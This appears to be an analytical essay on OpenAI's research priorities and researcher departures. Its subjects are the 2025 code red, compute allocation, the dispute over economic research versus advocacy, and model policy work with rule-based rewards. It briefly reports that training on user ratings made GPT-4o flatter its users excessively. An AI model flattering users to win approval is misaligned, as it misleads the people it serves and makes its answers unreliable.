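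Bob McGrew, who led OpenAI's research before leaving the company, also thinks the main ideas already exist. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he names the Transformer, large-scale pre-training and reasoning, and expects them to shape the next decade or more. His support is useful because he no longer speaks for OpenAI, though he helped build what he is praising. But he expected diminishing returns from pre-training in 2025, and Chen has since argued that pre-training is far from finished.

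OpenAI's definition of long-term research can include the search for better pre-training methods, reinforcement learning, alignment and new ideas that might scale in a different way. It seems to leave out little except running finished models for users and, perhaps, final training runs. Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had spent the previous six months strengthening its pre-training, which he described as playing "the long game". He also said the work had produced models that could compete with Gemini 3.

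The critics define long-term research more narrowly, though not all in the same way. The FT's sources spoke of "blue-sky" and experimental work and complained mainly about refusals of work outside language models, so the subject matters most to them. Tworek cares more about risk. According to The Decoder's summary, he wants to do risky fundamental research that is no longer possible at a company that prioritises measures such as user growth. His own work on reasoning used language models, so he is unlikely to think that using them disqualifies a project.

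The share of a lab's compute that counts as long-term research depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for a final training run, 75 for other work to improve language models and 15 for everything else. If all of this counts as long-term research, the figure is 100, or 90 without the final training run. If only work outside language models counts, it is 15. By Tworek's standard it might be 30 or 40, depending on how many of the language-model experiments were truly risky. If the lab then moved 10 of the 15 units to other language-model work, the figure of 90 or 100 would stay the same, although researchers outside language models would have lost two-thirds of their compute.

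The two sides disagree about how far a project may depart from methods that already work, and timelines have little to do with it. Both are planning only a few years ahead. Tworek believes that AGI will require continual learning and could arrive by 2029, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI wants its automated researcher by March 2028. Pachocki also doesn't accept that continual learning lies outside OpenAI's current path.

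OpenAI clearly didn't begin its work on language models to serve a chatbot, which supports its leaders' case. Pachocki wrote that the company began to organise its research around "a small number of very scalable directions" in about 2017, five years before ChatGPT. He also told Effron that he had expected something like AI video to become popular first, which would have forced OpenAI to make trade-offs to protect its long-term work on text. But the research that led OpenAI to scale up in 2017 also included robotics and systems that learned by playing against themselves, so a lab can believe in scaling without concentrating on language.

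A project's risk is a better test of whether it is exploratory than its subject. By that standard, OpenAI's work on reasoning in 2023 was exploratory and its six-month push on pre-training in 2025 mostly wasn't, though both concerned language models. Tworek's proposed work on continual learning also counts as exploratory, whether or not Pachocki was right to turn it down. Chen has never said how much of OpenAI's compute goes to exploratory projects.

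## The case that competition forced the choice

Some former employees accept that OpenAI took resources away from exploratory research but defend the decision. They say Google and Anthropic had caught up, and that a company in such an expensive race has to concentrate on what it already does well. Altman reached much the same conclusion in December 2025, when he declared the "code red".

### The code red

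Altman sent his memo to employees on Monday, 1 December. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot. To make room for it, he delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, the Associated Press (2025) reported. He also wanted side projects such as Sora to pause for eight weeks, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

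OpenAI ranks urgency as yellow, orange or red, and before the December code red it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. It had also declared earlier code reds in response to the Chinese lab DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. PC Gamer reported that Altman expected to declare one or two code reds a year "for a long time". The December one was unusually long, but the practice wasn't new.

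Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks before the memo. Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on several important tests, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ as Rivals Surge Ahead in the AI Race*, and Claude was getting much better at writing code. Google credited part of Gemini 3's improvement to pre-training, which many people in the industry thought could yield little further improvement. Several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 were rumoured to have produced nothing better than its earlier models, according to Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*. If the rumours were right, Google was making progress in pre-training, supposedly OpenAI's greatest strength, while OpenAI was not.

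The figures for users were less alarming. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by October, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million a week. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once in the month, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than those numbers suggest. OpenAI looked weaker among business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of that market at 27%, against 40% for Anthropic and 21% for Google. OpenAI disputes these figures and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

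A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that developers would stop paying to build on OpenAI's models if Google's became clearly better, and that ChatGPT could lose its subscribers too if Google gave Gemini away. Google has tens of billions of dollars in cash and could afford to do this for years, but OpenAI needs its customers and investors to keep paying for its chips.

Most of what Altman postponed was commercial. Advertising and shopping were supposed to bring in money fairly soon, so in the code red OpenAI was hardly giving up science for revenue. Schechner and colleagues nevertheless saw Altman as taking sides in an old division within the company, between popularity with consumers and greatness in research. Their best evidence is an instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include users' one-click ratings of its answers. An earlier shift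 towards such ratings had helped make one model, GPT-4o, flatter its users excessively. The shift had also raised daily use, an increase that a person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

This instruction most closely matches the complaint from the FT's sources, because it directed the people who train models towards what keeps users coming back. But the code red can't explain most of what those sources described. It was due to end in late January, and they described requests refused over several months and closures over the past year, some of which must have come before Gemini 3. A longer period of competition might explain the refusals and closures.

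OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December and regained first place on many benchmarks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the model had been in development for months, but that the extra resources had helped with the launch. Altman then told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less "than we feared", according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*. He may have been understating the effect, but if he meant it, OpenAI had a little more time than the memo implied.

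### Why a race favours the known method

One former employee told the FT that Google and Anthropic had "consensus stronger models", and that this left OpenAI with "less of a luxury to slow down". An employee who worked on ChatGPT had told Fortune in December that the company had been getting distracted and would benefit from concentrating on its main product.

Their argument rests on what computer scientists call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploiting means improving a method that already works, and exploring means looking for a better one. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute a quarter, and every 10 units used on the known method improve its model by one point. The lab gains 10 points a quarter, and so does its rival. A new project would take 20 units a quarter for two years, so the lab would give up 16 points of ordinary progress. The project has a one-in-five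 chance of producing a method worth 100 points. On average it is worth 20 points, more than the 16 given up, so the lab should apparently go ahead.

Now suppose customers leave whichever lab falls behind. A lab that starts 20 points ahead can complete the whole project and still be in front at the end. One that starts three points ahead will be behind after two quarters, and it may then lose the revenue it needs for the other six. The project is equally promising for both labs, but only the first can finish it without risking that revenue. This is the best argument for OpenAI's choice because it shows how a sensible company could turn down research it expects to be worthwhile.

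The argument depends on the project being large. A test that took two units a quarter would set the lab back a fifth of a point, which no customer would notice. Competition is therefore a better excuse for refusing a big programme, as Tworek's may have been, than for giving a small team too few chips to test its idea. Pachocki would answer that small allocations of compute add up, but a lab can cap the total.

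The argument also assumes that the lab can keep up by using the known method. If a richer rival can always buy more compute, the lab will eventually fall behind, and research that is unlikely to succeed may be its best hope. OpenAI's leaders evidently think they can match Google's spending. A smaller company facing the same competition might decide to explore more.

Google's history offers some support for concentrating on a product. Its researchers invented the Transformer, but OpenAI was first to turn the design into a popular chatbot. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said his company would probably have launched one a few months later, once it had fixed more of the problems. After ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a code red of its own, merged its two main AI laboratories and put far more effort into language models. Within three years it had caught up. But Google could pay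 for this out of its search business, so it is an imperfect model for a company that loses money.

### Jenny Xiao and the value of habit

Jenny Xiao, the former OpenAI researcher turned investor, also defends the emphasis on ChatGPT, but from almost the opposite premise. The former employees think OpenAI must have a model as good as anyone's. Xiao told the FT that whether it has the best one is "the wrong question", because OpenAI is turning its technical lead into "platform lock-in". Someone who has years of conversations in ChatGPT, and has learned how to get good answers from it, may not think a slightly better rival is worth the trouble of switching.

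If Xiao is right, work on the product builds an advantage that a competitor can't remove by releasing a stronger model. But then OpenAI would have less reason to panic when one appears, and could fund more long-term research. Her argument supports spending on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that competition from Google forced OpenAI to take the money from exploratory research.

Altman's remark about Gemini 3 suggests that consumers keep using the same chatbot, at least for a few weeks. But habit could help Google more than OpenAI. Google has nine products with more than a billion users each, and the economist Ajay Agrawal told Fortune that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into everything.

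Developers seem much less loyal. Annualised revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Over the summer its growth slowed and OpenAI's Codex grew faster. Such rapid shifts give Xiao's idea little support in one of the markets where customers spend most on AI.

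### Simo's "side quests"

By spring, OpenAI's leaders were more worried about Anthropic. At a company-wide meeting in March 2026, Simo said, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Gizmodo reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and complained that fragmentation had slowed OpenAI and lowered the quality of its work, according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*. The company would concentrate on coding tools and business customers.

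Simo said that Altman and Mark Chen were deciding which areas should get less priority (Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*). Chen's involvement, six weeks after his statement to the FT, suggests that research was under review as well as products.

The cuts that followed fell mostly on products. OpenAI began winding down Sora, its Atlas web browser and a partnership with Disney, and moved resources to Codex, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later defended the policy in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that with so many competitors and so little spare compute, "you've got to focus." The policy wasn't perfectly consistent. In early April, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying a talk show, TBPN, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as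 top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

The change of target weakens the claim that competition left only one choice. In December Altman put the chatbot first and delayed work on some agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. By March the most urgent work was on coding agents, and Brockman told Stratechery that there was "some truth" in the criticism that OpenAI had been late to agents. The postponed agents were for health and shopping, so the code red may not have held Codex back. Still, a company can respond to a rival by concentrating on the wrong thing, and competition alone doesn't determine which product or line of research should get the chips.

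The technology analyst Benedict Evans had a different objection. In the *22 March 2026* issue of his newsletter, Evans (2026) described OpenAI's browser, video app and other products as experiments in finding "something more durable than a commodity model". If rival models are nearly interchangeable, a company that stops looking for another advantage has to keep beating its rivals on the models themselves, which is the most expensive competition in the industry. Evans was writing about products, but the same reasoning applies to research.

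### Did OpenAI bring the pressure on itself?

Tworek accepts that Google caught up, but he blames OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he said in his Core Memory interview that a company with such a head start should have stayed in front, and that OpenAI had made mistakes and moved too slowly. He also credited Google with making good decisions. On this view, the pressure of late 2025 was real but resulted partly from OpenAI's earlier choices.

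Altman later conceded much of this. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," he told TIME in August, and he named product direction and pre-training as the areas where OpenAI had fallen behind, eWeek reported. Tworek had been vague about which mistakes he meant. Altman's account does little to support the case for exploration, because pre-training is the best-established method. A lab that had fallen behind in pre-training would naturally want to increase the compute it spent there, and Chen says OpenAI did increase it in 2025.

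Tworek also admired Anthropic for doing so well with less compute and a smaller team, which suggests that OpenAI's difficulty was not simply a shortage of chips.

Another objection is that ChatGPT itself began as a side project, one that a manager cutting such projects in 2022 might well have cut. OpenAI released it that November as what Brockman calls a "low-key research preview". The company had been paying about 200 people to test it, which is not usually a sign that a product will be popular. GPT-4 had finished training in August, and Brockman expected that newer model to be the one that changed the world. He saw the chatbot, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, mainly as a way to get the computer systems ready.

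The example shows how badly even well-informed people can predict which project will matter. But ChatGPT took few resources to release because the model behind it already existed. The example is a good argument for letting small teams release odd things, as OpenAI did with some of the products that Simo later called distractions. It is less useful for deciding whether to give thousands of chips to a new learning method for two years.

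### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's results got worse before they got better. In April, The Wall Street Journal reported that slower user growth had caused the company to miss revenue goals, according to Roytburg (2026). ChatGPT was still growing, and by June it had about a billion users, according to Brockman in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. But in the second quarter, Anthropic took in more money than OpenAI for the first time.

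| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Anthropic revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $6.7 billion | 18% | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $10 billion | Almost 50% | $17 billion | About 47% |

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger, so their growth rates are safer to compare than their totals. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) also reported that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. Bloomberg credited the faster growth to new models, large price cuts and a greater emphasis on agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

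The recovery may not have lasted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Coding was the clearest success. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February and five million in early June. In July OpenAI put Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Together the two products had eight million weekly users within days, and by late August OpenAI reported 20 million. Some of that rise came from counting a second product and from offering both to people who already had ChatGPT. Xiao had a point here, because OpenAI's existing audience helped it sell something new.

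These gains came mostly after the March decision to favour coding and business. Business revenue passed consumer revenue in July. The year's results therefore support Simo's choice of target better than Altman's original push to improve the chatbot, although the two overlapped and work done in December could have produced gains months later.

OpenAI's models also rose in the rankings from their low point. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI was back among the leaders a year after the code red, but it had not regained the clear lead that Tworek says it wasted.

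OpenAI also bought far more compute, so focus alone may not explain all this. It raised $122 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI put its planned spending on compute for the year at about three times the 2025 figure. Brockman said that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 chips. He has also argued that if the leading labs improve at a similar pace, the one with the most compute will win.

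Growth in OpenAI's total compute could give its main models more additional compute than a change in priorities would. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2025 and used 70 for its main models. In 2026 it has 300 units and decides to focus, raising the main models' share from 70% to 80%. They receive 240 units, 170 more than before. Without the change in priorities they would have received 210, so the growth in compute accounts for 140 of the extra units and the change in priorities for 30. OpenAI has not published the real shares. Focus can also help in ways that compute doesn't measure, for example by freeing good engineers or ending arguments about what to build.

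To separate the effect of more compute from the effect of cutting side projects, we would need a lab that tripled its compute and kept its side projects, or one that cut them on a fixed budget. Anthropic did well with less compute, but it is a poor control because it had concentrated on coding for longer and had different people and customers. The price cuts and the July merger of products make OpenAI's commercial results even harder to interpret.

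A single year is also too short to show what OpenAI gave up. In the earlier example, the lab that refuses the long shot looks better in each of the first eight quarters, whether or not the refused project would have worked. Tworek accepts that the Transformer could still improve, so both he and the defenders of focus would have expected better models from OpenAI in 2026.

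## Tom Cunningham's case: economic research was turning into advocacy

Tom Cunningham had grown frustrated with limits on what OpenAI's economists could publish about AI's effects on the economy, not with a lack of compute.

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported the resignation and the reasons for it in December, and the FT linked it to the ChatGPT push in February 2026. The complaint hardly changed between the two reports. In the FT article as The Irish Times carried it, Criddle credited WIRED and wrote that Cunningham had suggested OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. The FT's link to ChatGPT was new, and Cunningham could be right about the research even if that link is wrong.

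### What WIRED reported

Cunningham gave his reasons in a parting message to colleagues. According to eWeek, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. eWeek attributes the phrase to WIRED's sources, so WIRED may not have seen the message itself.

The charge grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* left out the tension and reported that the team was essentially working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, changed "advocacy" to "propaganda". Cunningham's quoted words support only the milder charge that researchers felt a tension, and researchers who feel one may still be publishing honest work under pressure.

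Four people also told WIRED that at least two members of the team had quit in frustration, according to Landymore. Nobody has named the second person, so outsiders can't check why they left. The sources said OpenAI had become more "guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and preferred to publish good news. An economist who had previously worked with OpenAI, also speaking anonymously, said it was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology.

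The accounts in eWeek and Gizmodo, and Landymore's article in Futurism, don't identify any study that OpenAI blocked or altered. A title or a rejected draft would have made the charge much easier to test.

According to WIRED, the economists' manager was Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist, who reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Lehane worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase, and Gizmodo noted that his skill at damage control earned him the nickname "master of disaster". His job gives him good reason to worry about how politicians and the public will see a finding on job losses.

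In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and put Chatterji in charge of the team's economic research group, Fortune (2024) reported. About a year later, OpenAI's economists were in a chain of command under Lehane, its head of global affairs. This arrangement gave them little formal separation from the people who defend OpenAI's reputation, though it doesn't prove that anyone interfered, and Lehane may never have read a draft.

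### OpenAI's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns shortly after Cunningham left, in a Slack message to staff that WIRED saw. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", and denied wanting people to avoid those subjects. He argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it is also the leading company putting AI into the world, and that people therefore expect it "to take agency for the outcomes".

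Kwon may have meant only that OpenAI should publish its findings and then act on them, which few people would object to. But a manager could also take the message to mean that OpenAI should withhold a finding until it can offer a remedy. Research on job losses could then go unpublished for a long time, because there is no agreed remedy for them. Kwon also accepted part of Cunningham's premise, that OpenAI can't treat its research as a purely academic institution would.

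Rob Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company suppressed research. He told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024. He said the team's "rigorous analysis" helps OpenAI, policymakers and the public understand how people use AI and how it is changing the economy, including the benefits and the places where "societal impacts or disruptions may arise".

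Friedlander was probably right that the team was studying more subjects. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, a later statement of the team's approach, lists layoffs, changes inside firms, AI that speeds up research and the distribution of economic power among the team's subjects. But Cunningham was complaining about what happened to the results. A team can take on more subjects and still have less freedom to publish its findings, especially if its growing audience makes executives more careful.

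A company that warns about job losses is not necessarily more impartial, since such warnings can also serve its interests. eWeek contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. Whether or not he was right, his reaction shows that publishing such a warning can hurt a company politically, which gives OpenAI a reason to be careful.

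### The research OpenAI did publish

OpenAI published research on jobs well before the dispute. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much American work language models could affect. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities from O\*NET, a database that describes 1,016 American occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model, or software built on one, would help a person do each piece of work significantly faster without loss of quality. If so, the researchers called the work "exposed".

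The researchers found about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. The share with at least half affected depends heavily on the software people build around the models. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the models alone, but up to 49% had half or more exposed when the researchers included other generative models and added software.

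Eloundou and colleagues did not predict layoffs. Their measure does not distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that replace them, and they gave no dates. Still, the paper published a large and potentially alarming estimate of AI's reach when ChatGPT was already popular. OpenAI was willing to publish such a number in 2023, but that is weak evidence of its policy two years later.

Cunningham's main publication from OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT*, came out in September 2025, the month he left. His co-authors included Chatterji and the Harvard economist David Deming, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the study as a working paper. It used an automated system to classify a sample of conversations while protecting users' privacy. It found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately male, but that gap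 had narrowed sharply, and use was growing faster in lower-income countries.

These findings are favourable to OpenAI, but an independent economist would also want to know them. OpenAI announced the study in *How people are using ChatGPT*, which reported that the sample contained 1.5 million conversations and that the service had 700 million weekly users. It then presented the spread of ChatGPT as support for the company's belief that access to AI should be "a basic right". A count of conversations can't show that people have a right to a product, only that they like it. OpenAI attached a political message to research, which is close to the tension Cunningham described. He helped write the paper, but it isn't clear who wrote the announcement.

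In December 2025, the month of WIRED's report, OpenAI released a survey of business users. Its best-known result was that AI saved people 40 to 60 minutes a day. eWeek applied the figure to users of OpenAI's products, while Gizmodo applied it to the average worker. Only eWeek's version is justified, because people at companies that pay for AI are unlikely to be typical workers. A survey also measures how much time people believe they saved, which may differ from how much they actually saved.

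Fifty minutes is about a tenth of an eight-hour day, so if the estimate is right, a company with 100 employees could do more work, or do the same work with about 90 people. Reporting the result as time saved draws attention to the extra work rather than the possible job cuts. WIRED's sources mentioned this report as an example of the positive findings OpenAI preferred. It is a fair example, though nothing about it suggests that the number was dishonest.

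### The April 2026 jobs study

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), OpenAI's most direct work on job losses, came seven months after Cunningham left. It sorted 921 occupations into four groups based on whether AI could do much of the work, whether the job would still need a person, and whether lower prices would bring in enough new customers to keep the workers busy. A job may need a person because the law requires one, the work is physical, or customers value the human relationship.

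The elasticity of demand measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI lets each worker produce 10% more and the price falls by 10%. If customers then buy 15% more, the employer needs about 5% more workers, but if they buy only 4% more, it needs about 5% fewer. The same technology can therefore add jobs in one occupation and remove them in another.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Working time AI could affect | Working time with matching ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
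|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

The high-risk group includes data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders. But Richmond also listed among the study's main findings that employment may decline in the 24% of jobs that will reorganise. The two groups together account for 42% of US jobs, or more than 60 million. Richmond insisted that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, but the company probably would not have published them if it had a firm rule against bad news about employment.

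This is the best public evidence against Cunningham's charge, but it dates from April 2026, four months after WIRED's story. OpenAI may have become more open because of the story, or the study may already have been under way when the story appeared. In either case, we can't tell from the study what the economists could publish in the summer of 2025.

The company described the results more gently on its website. The study had found that 24% of jobs "may see declining employment", but OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) called the same jobs "likely to reorganize". Readers learned only further down the page that AI could reduce the labour needed for some activities in those jobs. OpenAI filed the page under "Global Affairs", the name of Lehane's department. The full study was public, so OpenAI hid nothing, but many more people will read a short web page than a 30-page report.

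The study's methods are also open to doubt. It used GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, to judge which jobs need a person, and it used OpenAI's models to estimate how customers would respond to lower prices. Richmond called the price estimates "GPT-generated proxies" and warned readers not to treat them as good causal evidence. Not all of the estimates err in OpenAI's favour. Those for teachers ranged from -0.3 to -0.45, while Richmond cited a published figure of -0.72 for Wisconsin. A number closer to zero means demand grows less when the price falls, so the models' estimates make the outlook for teachers worse.

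The ratings of what AI can do came from Eloundou and colleagues, who made them in 2023. Richmond acknowledged that AI can now, in some formats, train users and meet with management, two parts of a software developer's job that the ratings treated as less exposed. Ratings from 2023 probably understate what AI could do by 2026, which makes the results more reassuring.

Richmond tested the groups against ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025. A task counted in full if it appeared in work-related conversations at least as often as its share of working time would predict. As Richmond reported, people used ChatGPT about three times as much for work in high-risk jobs as in jobs facing less immediate pressure, but most of the difference arises because AI can do more of the work in high-risk jobs. As a share of possible use, actual use was highest in the jobs Richmond expects to grow because of AI,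 at about 31%, compared with 26% for high-risk jobs, 22% for those expected to reorganise and 23% for the rest. We therefore can't tell from the usage data which of the exposed jobs will shrink, and the forecast of growth or decline still depends on the models' estimates.

The unemployment figures look comforting because joblessness rose most in the group that AI affects least. Richmond concluded only that it remains hard to link AI to the labour market as a whole. One reason for caution is that the method assigns unemployed people to their most recent occupation. Someone who left university and never found a first job has no previous occupation, so the comparison could miss damage to entry-level hiring. OpenAI raised a similar problem in its web summary, noting that changes may appear in hiring or wages before layoffs.

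Later publications in 2026 covered both gains and disruption. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. It presented this mainly as AI expanding what people can do. An engineer who can now write marketing copy has gained an ability, but the company's marketing staff may have lost some work. In November, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork reported in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier: AI’s effect on freelance work* that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

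Chatterji has been more reassuring in public. At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in mid-2026, he said that the feared mass loss of jobs had not happened and that software development jobs had not fallen as many people expected, according to 杨 in *AI会带来失业？*. Although this conclusion suits OpenAI, the bank's own researchers had also said they saw no sign of mass layoffs caused by AI.

On the whole, these publications suggest that OpenAI publishes bad news in careful language rather than banning it. That is milder than what WIRED's sources described, but it is consistent with Cunningham's reference to a tension.

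### Why published work can't settle the charge

A company can mislead readers by choosing which accurate studies to publish. Suppose its economists finish 20 sound studies, ten with good news about AI and ten with bad news, and the company publishes nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones. Three-quarters of the published studies would be favourable, although the full set was evenly split. Checking the published studies for errors would not reveal this selection.

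Some of the selection may happen before anyone writes a paper. If economists think managers will object to a study of layoffs, they may propose something else. There would then be no rejected draft to leak, and the managers could honestly say they had never blocked the work. Testing Cunningham's charge properly would require a list of the projects his team proposed and began, with the reason each unpublished one stopped. Medical researchers often register trials in advance, partly because a public list makes missing results easier to notice.

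OpenAI has taken a useful step by giving outsiders more data. In October 2026, its *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced a release covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Economists can download the figures, compare them with employment statistics and publish the results independently. But OpenAI still decides what the release includes, and records of what people ask ChatGPT can't show who lost a job because a colleague used it. They also can't show what OpenAI's own economists wanted to publish in 2025.

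### Miles Brundage's earlier complaint

Brundage, whose team had included the economists, left OpenAI in October 2024, before Cunningham, and he too had a complaint about publishing. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he was leaving to work on problems that affect the whole AI industry, to have more freedom to publish, and to be more independent. He wanted to study the economic effects of AI, among other subjects.

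Brundage thought the difficulty came partly from OpenAI's fame. He wrote that so many people reviewed the company's publications from so many angles that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". If lawyers, policy staff and product managers each ask for reasonable changes, a paper can take months or lose its main point, even if nobody wants to hide bad news. Brundage was also friendlier towards OpenAI than Cunningham appears to have been, and called it an exciting place for many kinds of work.

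His account still makes Cunningham's more believable. About a year apart, two researchers who worked on related subjects complained about publishing at OpenAI, and Brundage did so publicly under his own name. Fortune also recalled that Altman, before the board briefly removed him in 2023, had berated board member Helen Toner for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner was a director rather than an employee, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviewed its researchers' papers, but it shows that Altman could react badly to unwelcome research.

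### Cunningham since leaving

Cunningham has said much less about leaving than Tworek or Brundage. On his website, he describes himself as "ex-OpenAI" and still lists the ChatGPT paper among his work, but he doesn't explain his departure there or on his résumé. He had opportunities to speak about it between his resignation and WIRED's report, when he gave talks at Yale, the University of Chicago, the Bank of England and elsewhere. The public therefore knows his complaint almost entirely from a private message that other people described to a reporter.

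Cunningham writes in his résumé that he was one of the most senior data scientists at OpenAI, Twitter and Meta, and that he advised on content moderation, competition law and company strategy. Someone with that background would have expected a company to review its employees' research before releasing it. This makes it less likely, though not impossible, that he left over a routine delay.

According to his METR profile, he now works on models of recursive self-improvement and on time horizons, which measure AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In July 2026 METR published his survey of ways to measure AI agents' abilities, including how their performance changes as users spend more money on them. In August he and his colleague Nate Rush examined whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, using public records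 of those discoveries. Both projects concern what AI can do rather than how it affects workers, so they offer few clues about the research he had wanted to publish at OpenAI.

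## Andrea Vallone and the work on ChatGPT users in distress

Andrea Vallone's research was about ChatGPT itself, so her departure doesn't easily fit the claim that OpenAI neglected research in order to improve its chatbot. She spent three years at the company and built its model policy team, which decides how a model should answer in difficult situations. In her last year she led research on users who became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT or seemed to be in a mental health crisis. The only complaint the FT reported in her case was that the job had been "impossible".

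### How a policy becomes a training signal

A chatbot policy has to be much more precise than "be safe". If someone mentions self-harm, the model could refuse to continue, offer sympathy, give a telephone number or ask a question, and somebody has to decide which is best. The model policy team writes guides, called taxonomies, that sort such conversations into types and describe good and bad replies to each. OpenAI's advertisement for a job on the team, *Model Policy Manager* (2026), describes the post as "embedded in our research teams" and says that the work directly informs how the company trains models.

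Vallone helped to develop rule-based rewards, a technique for training a model on a policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote with nine others, describes the method. Developers normally ask people to compare a model's replies, train a second model to score replies by predicting those preferences, and then adjust the chatbot to score higher. But raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one experiment, some raters favoured replies to users at risk of self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a mistake can mean paying for a new set of ratings.

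To make a rule-based reward, researchers first break the policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the ordinary score for helpfulness:

total score = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

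To set the weights, the researchers generate example replies whose correct ranking is known from the policy. The software then adjusts the weights until the better replies score higher. Training pushes the chatbot towards replies with a high total score.

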